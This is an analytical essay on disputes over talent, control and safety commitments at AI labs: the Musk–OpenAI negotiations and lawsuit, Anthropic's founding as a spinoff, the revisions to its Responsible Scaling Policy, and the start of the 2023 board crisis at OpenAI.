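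If xAI's case had got further, the company would have had to prove that a stolen file influenced an AI model that even its developers can't fully explain. Tishler suggests that a court might infer this from how quickly the defendant made progress. In WeRide v. Huang (2019), a judge granted an injunction against a self-driving start-up partly because it had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. This would be harder to argue about a frontier lab, since all of them improve quickly and any of them might make a sudden advance on its own.

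A lawsuit can still do real damage to a lab, as Apple's case against OpenAI shows. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, alleging that the two took trade secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that Apple later accused at least 11 other former employees of keeping or using its information. According to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026), the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. In October OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues.

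OpenAI and the two employees deny the allegations. On 27 November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of stealing secrets by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. Apple denies this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026), OpenAI also said that 400 people had left Apple to join it and that Apple was trying to intimidate others into staying. Apple could not lawfully have used noncompetes to stop its Californian staff from leaving, but an engineer thinking of joining OpenAI must now consider the risk of being sued personally.

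## The 2017 fight over control of OpenAI

In 2017, OpenAI was a nonprofit with 55 staff that depended heavily on donations from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had co-founded it two years earlier with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. Sutskever and Brockman led the technical work, and California law allowed them to leave and start a competitor. Musk could keep them only by agreement, and that autumn he, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to negotiate one but failed.

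Most of the evidence comes from the lawsuit Musk later brought. OpenAI (2024) published some of the emails and text messages, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) added notes of a call and parts of Brockman's private journal. The documents date from the time of the dispute, but OpenAI chose them and wrote the commentary. Musk's reading of the events comes from his court filings and his lawyers' arguments.

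### The plan for a company

The founders wanted to form a company because they needed more computing power. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should expand from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. The new GPUs would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year, and spending would have to keep growing exponentially. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

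Brockman reported the next day that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later into a government project. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

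Musk clearly supported a for-profit company at this point, but the two sides disagree about what kind. His lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The fuller call notes from September show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". A C-corp is an ordinary American company, and by a B-corp the founders meant a company with a stated public purpose. Musk also said the nonprofit should continue "in some form". The notes support OpenAI's main point, that Musk supported a for-profit company, but they also show that he expected the company to have a charitable purpose.

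### Musk's terms

On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's go-between, texted Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors and the holders of common stock would elect three, in practice Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to perhaps sixteen as investors and independent members joined, leaving him with a quarter of the votes.

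Under Musk's plan, the board could add or remove a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, his four appointees could have blocked every new member and kept their majority for as long as he liked. The other three could have blocked new members too, but that would only have preserved his control. They would have lost their seats if they left the company, whereas Musk's seats came with his investment. The plan did not oblige him to let the board grow, though he may have intended to let his share of the votes shrink, and he wrote that if everyone else on the board opposed him, "we should probably lose".

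The board also mattered for safety. In November 2015, Altman had proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Under such a rule, whoever controlled the board would decide which technologies posed that danger.

Some of the most striking claims about Musk's demands come from his opponents. OpenAI says he wanted majority ownership partly to help accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Brockman told the jury in 2026 that Musk stormed out of a meeting when the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). He also testified that Musk had called an early forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid", and that this made the other co-founders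 doubt Musk had the patience to run the company, as Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports.

The talks continued after August, when Brockman placed the angry meeting. In the email of 13 September, Musk praised the "quality of discussion" and said he had "a really good feeling about this". Two days later his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation that was to become the new OpenAI.

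### The emails of 20 September

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to make their final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. The commitment involved a non-solicit agreement, which typically bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues. OpenAI's copy of the email describes the two men as considering a final commitment "(even the non-solicit agreement)", while the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has "given the non-solicit agreement". With either wording, Musk was seeking some protection against losing the team.

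The two researchers said they would give up their shares and personal control and make themselves "easily firable" to work with Musk, but they objected to a structure that could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Although he had told them he did not want such control, the negotiation had convinced them it was extremely important to him. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear and thought it was a bad idea to give Musk the chance to create one.

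They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that they had not pressed the issue of control earlier because they were thinking about how much money they might make in two or three years.

Musk replied nine minutes later, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He then added that the terms under discussion were no longer on offer. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

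Each side feared hold-up. OpenAI had already spent Musk's donations, mostly on building a team and its knowledge, and he could not get them back if the team left. According to Brockman's notes from November, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash. Sutskever and Brockman were being asked to put years of work into a company whose code, computers and name would belong to someone they could not remove. If Musk later broke his word about sharing control, they could quit, but the company would keep any AGI it had built.

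No arrangement could protect both Musk and the researchers. A firm commitment to stay would have reassured Musk, but it would have removed the researchers' only check on him. If they remained free to leave, he would keep funding people who might become his competitors. More money could not fix this, since the researchers had already offered to give up their shares.

Musk's threat was credible because he could stop donating whenever he liked. Brockman testified that Musk did stop his regular donations to the operating budget but kept paying for office space until 2020, according to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. The threat still failed to get Musk the commitment he wanted.

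### Was the ability to leave their greatest power?

Musk had apparently tried to reassure the researchers by telling them they could always leave. His statement is known only from their reply, in which they wrote, "We disagree with your statement that our ability to leave is our greatest power". They argued that the company would be "much more important than any individual" once it was on track to build AGI.

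In the earlier bargaining example, the lab was worth 100 with its founder and 60 without, and the founder, who could earn 10 elsewhere, got 25. Suppose the lab is now close to AGI and is worth 1,000 with the founder and 950 without. The founder accounts for only 5 per cent of the lab's value, down from 40 per cent, but can bargain for (1,000 − 950 + 10)/2, or 30, because the lab is worth so much more. So Sutskever and Brockman's argument does not hold as far as money is concerned. It would hold if the lab could replace them at almost no loss, which is possible if the AI can do their research.

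Their argument is much stronger for control, which was what worried them. Suppose sole control of the small lab is worth 20 to the funder, and the founder will leave unless the funder gives it up. Losing the founder would reduce the lab's value by 40, so a funder who owned all of it would give up sole control. At the larger lab, sole control might be worth 200 to him because it now means control over AGI. Losing the founder would reduce that lab's value by only 50, so he would keep control and let the founder go. These numbers are invented, but as a lab nears AGI, the value of controlling it probably does rise faster than the value of any one researcher.

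Their phrase "any individual" matters a great deal. If the founder could take most of the staff along and leave the large lab worth only 400, the funder would lose 600 by refusing and would have to back down, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 when nearly all of the staff threatened to follow Altman out. A non-solicit agreement is designed to prevent such departures, so Sutskever and Brockman would have given up the form of exit most likely to work against a controlling owner.

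In 2017 they were still very hard to replace. Brockman wrote in his journal that November that "right now we have this great position of power", but that it could "all go away very quickly". They used this power by refusing to sign.

### October and November

According to OpenAI, Zilis told the two men in early October that, as a commitment to the nonprofit, Musk now wanted two more board seats, a promise not to quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement. The two men considered these terms but never accepted them. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and worried that Musk could start a competitor "without consequence" while they were tied to OpenAI.

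Brockman's journal entry of 6 November became the most contested document in the case. He wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" and that "the true answer is that we want him [Musk] out". He also wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because if they turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him, and wrote that Musk would be correct.

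Musk's lawyers presented the entry as proof that the founders hid their plans from him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why they should not accept Musk's terms, since accepting them and then forming a company would have been deceptive. The wider text gives this some support, since Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that Sutskever felt they morally should not push Musk out. But the entry shows that by November they wanted a for-profit company that Musk would not control, and that Brockman thought they were not being fully open with him about it. Quitting and "doing our own thing" was third on their list of options, after a company with suitable controls and a well-funded nonprofit, so Musk had some reason to worry that they might leave.

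Brockman also had financial reasons to refuse Musk. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he wrote "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" in his 2017 journal and testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Refusing Musk turned out to be very profitable, though the fear of an AGI dictatorship may also have been sincere.

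### Tesla, Karpathy and Musk's exit

Musk hired a researcher away from OpenAI before the negotiations over its structure began. In early 2017, OpenAI says, he asked it to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent a good deal of time on it, and Musk then hired Karpathy. The Verge (2026), covering the trial, quotes Musk as saying that he had "an apology and a confession" about offering Karpathy the job of running Autopilot, which Karpathy had accepted. Musk was the first of these founders to draw talent away from OpenAI, though he later demanded a firm commitment to stay.

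After the September talks collapsed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially, but that the team did not want to work there. Joining Tesla would have solved the money problem but made the control problem worse, since Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla had a duty to maximize shareholder returns. In the journal, their order of preference was a B-corp, then the nonprofit, then Tesla. They also believed that Musk would build a competing AGI project inside Tesla whatever they decided.

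On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". According to OpenAI, his position that month was that it would fail "unless we merged into Tesla", but this email is less absolute. He named two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and added "Perhaps both simultaneously". He also threatened again to withdraw, saying he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and publicly distance himself from OpenAI if things did not improve.

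Brockman's reply that evening included something close to a safety commitment. He wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", put more effort into safety, and make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk had pressed for "immediate and dramatic action" to keep Google from leaving everyone else behind. Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course, and in the same email asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He evidently saw no conflict between growing that fast and refusing to race.

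Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. According to OpenAI, at a farewell meeting on 20 February he encouraged the staff to try to raise the billions of dollars they needed and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, the only place he believed could fund it.

The two sides had very different views of OpenAI's prospects without Musk. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". After an earlier argument over fundraising, Brockman had noted that "one of the two of us is not based in reality". A founder who believes a lab will fail without him expects it to accept almost any terms, but its other leaders will refuse them if they think they can find the money elsewhere.

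OpenAI raised the money by creating the kind of company it had negotiated over with Musk, but without him. In March 2019 it announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that limited investors' returns and was governed by the nonprofit. Microsoft began investing that year. Altman later told Musk in a text message that this structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". According to OpenAI, Musk's only comment on the draft announcement was that it should make clear he had no financial interest in the company. OpenAI also says he turned down offers of shares. Musk founded a competing lab, xAI, in 2023.

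The other founders had kept Musk from gaining control, but they had not committed OpenAI to remaining a nonprofit. Brockman had promised only to try to keep it one, and the need for capital that had started the negotiations remained after Musk left.

### The lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and sued again in federal court that August. He said he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business for their own benefit. He dropped his fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the allegation that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose.

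Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with DeepMind. Before the trial, they had also argued in a motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025) that Musk sued too late, citing time limits of two or three years, depending on the claim.

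The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. They concluded that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft.

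OpenAI won the case, but the jurors answered only two of the eight questions on the verdict form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether the founders had broken it. The verdict does not confirm OpenAI's account of 2017 or settle whether a donor can hold an AI lab to its founding promises. It does show that a founder who has left and wants to enforce such a promise must act soon after learning that the lab may break it.

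Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*). When he learned of the plans is a question of fact, which appeals courts are reluctant to reopen. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

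## Anthropic: a spinoff founded over disagreement about safety

In December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. OpenAI expected the project to "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and said it supported the move. The project became Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

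Amodei's sister Daniela, who had co-led OpenAI's work on language models, handled the exit negotiations with the group's lawyers. Others who left around the same time included Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work; Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside AI models; and the researchers Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Several of them had built GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. California law let the group start a competitor straight away.

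### What the founders and OpenAI say

Amodei discussed the split from OpenAI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025. He said that in 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders came to believe that AI models would keep improving with more computing power and training data. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed. Amodei's group also concluded that such an important technology had to be built very carefully, but "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He declined to give the reasons in detail.

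In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he put more weight on trust. He said there had been valid disagreements about safety, but that disagreement alone would not have made him leave, and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he thought OpenAI's leaders were dishonest about their values and motives. According to The Decoder, he also said that people above him made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, even though he led the GPT-3 project. None of these statements identifies a particular safety measure that OpenAI refused to take, so outsiders can't easily check them.

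NDTV quotes Amodei's advice to others as "Don't argue with someone else's vision", which in Hirschman's terms means choosing exit over voice. But he had spent years arguing inside OpenAI and had used the possibility of leaving to get his way, as a March 2026 Wall Street Journal account describes. The account, republished by To Vima, is based on interviews with people at both companies.

In 2017, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the other two they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job, which seemed to conflict with the promise.

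In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research and got it. Altman told the board that Amodei would report directly to him and that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". Within months they were fighting again. When Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

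Amodei's earlier demands had won him promises and a title, but no vote on questions OpenAI had not yet decided. His last demand came closer to asking for a share of real control. It was also credible, because a group was already forming around him to start a company.

The same account says the founders also left over power, credit and personal grievances. For example, Amodei was angry that Altman and Brockman had not told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI until 2024, criticized Amodei's demands in his October 2025 testimony for Musk's lawsuit, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. In a 2023 memo to the board, he had faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He testified that Altman should have rejected these demands outright because they were unfair, but admitted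 that he did not know precisely what they were.

Brockman now sees a difference of philosophy between himself and Amodei, according to the Journal. In 2016 he argued with Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy concerned with AI risk and later married Daniela, about whom AI developers should warn of what was coming. Brockman wanted to tell the whole American public, while the other two thought it might be better to tell the government first. Brockman took this to mean that they did not want the public to know.

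Testimony at the 2026 trial offers some evidence that Amodei cared about safety before he had a company to promote. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, told the jury that he had called Musk's rushed plans for AGI reckless at a staff meeting, and that Musk called him a jackass. According to The American Bazaar (2026), Amodei and another colleague later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass, engraved "Never stop being a jackass for safety." The trophy doesn't explain why Amodei resigned almost three years later.

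The two sides' accounts are compatible. A researcher who thinks a lab's leaders are careless has good reason to want authority over them, and an ambitious researcher would make the same demands.

### A model of spinoffs born of disagreement

Economists had described this kind of departure before OpenAI existed. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) examined the leading spinoffs in the car, semiconductor and laser industries. Many of the founders had left because their employer rejected an idea they believed in, or because they disagreed with how the company was run. Eight people who had fallen out with their employer, the physicist William Shockley, founded Fairchild Semiconductor in 1957, and it later produced 24 spinoffs, including Intel.

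In Klepper and Thompson's model, a firm chooses a strategy x without knowing the best one, θ. The firm is worth A − (θ − x)², so its value falls faster and faster as x moves away from θ. Each manager estimates θ from the evidence they gather, and the firm follows an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose estimate is θᵢ expects the firm to lose (θᵢ − x)² by choosing x instead. If that loss is at least k, the cost of organising a new firm, the manager leaves and founds one.

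Colleagues who share their evidence and know how reliable it is should end up agreeing. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that one manager has better evidence than the rest and that the other managers don't realise it. The other managers weigh everyone's evidence equally, while he gives more weight to his own.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market, or 7.5 on a scale from 0 (all market) to 10 (all public good). The other numbers here are invented. If his colleagues favour 4 and he has a fifth of the influence, the lab chooses 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 4, or 4.7. If he measures his loss as the squared distance from his ideal, he loses 2.8²,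 or 7.84, so he stays if founding a new lab would mean a loss of 10.

If he loses his influence, the lab moves to 4, the loss rises to 12.25 and he leaves. Even if he kept his influence, he would leave if eager investors lowered the cost of founding a lab to 7. A promotion that gave him half the influence would move the lab to 5.75 and reduce the loss to about 3. On this reading, the 2019 promotion was a sensible attempt to keep him, but it failed because it gave him less influence than he had expected.

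Klepper and Thompson also report that spinoffs are more common around a change of chief executive, and that better firms produce more spinoffs and more successful ones. Both findings fit Anthropic, since Altman had taken charge of OpenAI after Musk's exit and OpenAI had just built GPT-3. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, add that some founders leave to pursue old ideas that their employer is abandoning. This may describe Anthropic better. Amodei says OpenAI was founded on the promise of building AI the right way, and it launched its first commercial product in 2020.

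The model fits less well in other respects. It assumes that managers honestly tell each other what they believe, whereas Amodei says he left because his superiors did not. It also assumes that they all want the same thing and differ only about how to get it. If Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much a small risk of catastrophe should count against a successful product, more evidence about the product would not have resolved the disagreement.

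Klepper and Thompson also leave out competition between the spinoff and its parent, which matters most for a lab whose founders fear a race. When the dissenter leaves in the example, one lab at 4.7 becomes two, a new one at 7.5 and the old one, now at 4. The founder now runs a lab he approves of, but the old lab is less cautious than before and has a competitor. Anthropic's later success also does not show that its founders were right about safety. Klepper and Thompson acknowledge that if dissenters have superior ideas, the success of their spinoffs is "virtually built into the model", but success in the model means the value of the firm.

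### From restraint to the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held it back for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure how safe the model was and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". He believes Anthropic could have had the success that ChatGPT had that November, and that waiting had real commercial consequences.

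The delay did not prevent a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Claude helped to start the race even though Anthropic had held it back. But OpenAI already had a suitable model and was preparing GPT-4, so it might have launched a chatbot only a little later without pressure from Anthropic.

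Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. A year later it released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Some people who had spoken to Anthropic's leaders were surprised, because they had understood that the company would keep up with the frontier without pushing it forward. Anthropic had published no binding promise to that effect.

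Training these models took a lot of money. Anthropic began in 2021 with $124 million, and by September 2023 it had raised billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon, according to Fortune (2023). Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported in late 2025 that Anthropic expected to reach $9 billion in annualised revenue by the end of that year, and that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised it another $15 billion. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Chang put the company's valuation at nearly a trillion dollars, higher than OpenAI's. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it compares.

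OpenAI's 2020 notice was therefore wrong about products. Amodei told Chang that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses because they value trust, while selling to consumers rewards engagement and even addiction. Altman criticised this choice after Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

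### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Critics argue that Anthropic's founders helped create the danger they had warned about. They took expertise in training large models from OpenAI and used it to build another lab. Google and Amazon, which had fallen behind OpenAI, could then invest in a second strong developer. Every good Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next model sooner, and Anthropic's reputation for caution may attract talented researchers who would otherwise not have worked on frontier models. If the founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might also have slowed it down from inside.

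Defenders answer that the race would have happened anyway. OpenAI had published its findings about the benefits of scale before the group left, and Google had more money and computing power than either of them. Defenders argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. They also argue that a lab needs frontier models to study the risks that appear only in them, and that customers, governments and competitors give more attention to a commercially important lab. They add that Amodei had already tried staying at OpenAI for more than four years.

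Amodei calls the intended effect a race to the top. He told Chang that other labs copy good practices out of admiration or to avoid looking bad. As an example, he said Google DeepMind took up interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, after Anthropic did. Anthropic worked on interpretability for about four years without commercial benefit and published the results. Amodei also said that cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China had cost the company several hundred million dollars, and that withholding Mythos from general release because of its hacking abilities had hurt the company commercially.

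These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety or national security. They don't settle the dispute, which depends on how its competitors responded, because a lab can behave well and still make others hurry. Amodei has called the two companies' histories "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But the comparison group in an experiment should not react to the treatment, and OpenAI has been reacting to Anthropic since at least 2022, if The Atlantic's report is right.

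The best evidence would be records of how labs decided when to release their models. The critics would be right if these showed that OpenAI or Google repeatedly cut testing short to stay ahead of Claude. Defenders would have a strong case if they showed that labs delayed models or added safeguards because Anthropic had done so. Lawsuits like Musk's occasionally make such records public. It would also help to know whether competitors use Anthropic's safety research in their own models, and whether that research required a frontier model. Release dates alone are weak evidence, because investment, chips and training methods all changed over the same period.

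Until such records appear, outsiders can look at whether competitors adopted Anthropic's safety practices, and whether anyone kept to them once they became expensive.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The practice Amodei cites most proudly is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic published in September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. An ASL-3 model might let an unskilled person carry out steps towards a biological weapon that would otherwise require a PhD in virology. Anthropic had to have matching safeguards against misuse and theft before training or releasing a model at a given level.

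Anthropic also said, in a statement quoted by PC Gamer, that the policy's system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its safety procedures. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders' judgement, and they were now asking outsiders to rely on a rule rather than on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

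OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower on the company's own scale, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which defined critical capability levels and allowed for pausing development or deployment if protections were not ready. In all three documents, tests for dangerous capabilities trigger stronger safeguards.

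Amodei said in 2025 that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. That is about right for OpenAI, but DeepMind took eight months, and Meta and xAI published nothing comparable until early 2025. Others also influenced the practice. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading labs in autumn 2023 to describe their policies on the subject before its AI safety summit. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish such frameworks. Anthropic probably made the practice spread faster by showing that a lab could adopt a framework and still compete, though governments might have got labs to adopt something similar without it.

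The three labs then added exceptions that made their promises depend partly on each other's behaviour, all within seven months. Version 2.0 of the RSP, from October 2024, said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was reaching dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Google's revised framework of February 2025 said that Google's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The dates don't prove that any lab copied another.

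Anthropic's policy did lead to safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it was not certain that the model needed them. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic said it would no longer abide by its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures were not keeping up with them, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, Anthropic argues in the new policy that one developer pausing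 while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic now expects to delay development only if its leaders judge both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Other parts of the policy are stricter than before. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of planned safety work and regular Risk Reports, and the policy sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic (2026) said the aim was to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far. The changes make it easier for outsiders to see how Anthropic assesses the danger, but they also leave Anthropic freer to go ahead.

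The person who led the drafting defended the change in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But they conceded that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

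A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* rejected this defence. The commenter wrote that Anthropic's employees had never told them the company would keep to the policy only if every other company adopted one, and that Anthropic could have stated this directly in the policy if it had been the plan. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and asks, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

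The drafter is right that the policy allowed revisions, but the critics have the stronger argument about what the promise was worth. A commitment to pause matters most when competitors are close behind and pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment under those conditions. The company can still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026 when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But its leaders now decide case by case, subject to a board partly chosen by an independent trust.

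The history of the RSP partly supports both sides. Competitors adopted the tests and thresholds, as the defenders had hoped, and Anthropic's example probably helped. But none of the three labs kept its safeguards independent of what the others did, and Anthropic, which blamed competition for the change, is a large part of the competition facing OpenAI and Google. If other labs respond to version 3.0 by publishing risk reports and letting outsiders review them, Anthropic will have led them towards more caution a second time, but if they only drop their own promises to pause, the critics will have the stronger case.

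## The staff threat that restored Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. About 745 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave together unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. This was a far larger group than Anthropic's founders had taken with them when they left OpenAI. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they gave way within five days.

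Journalists covered the week almost hour by hour, but the people involved gave their fullest accounts later, in depositions released from 2025 onward and at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. They testified under oath, though most had their own decisions to defend.

### Why the board acted

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the company that sold its products. By autumn 2023, three directors had left, leaving six. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on security and technology, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

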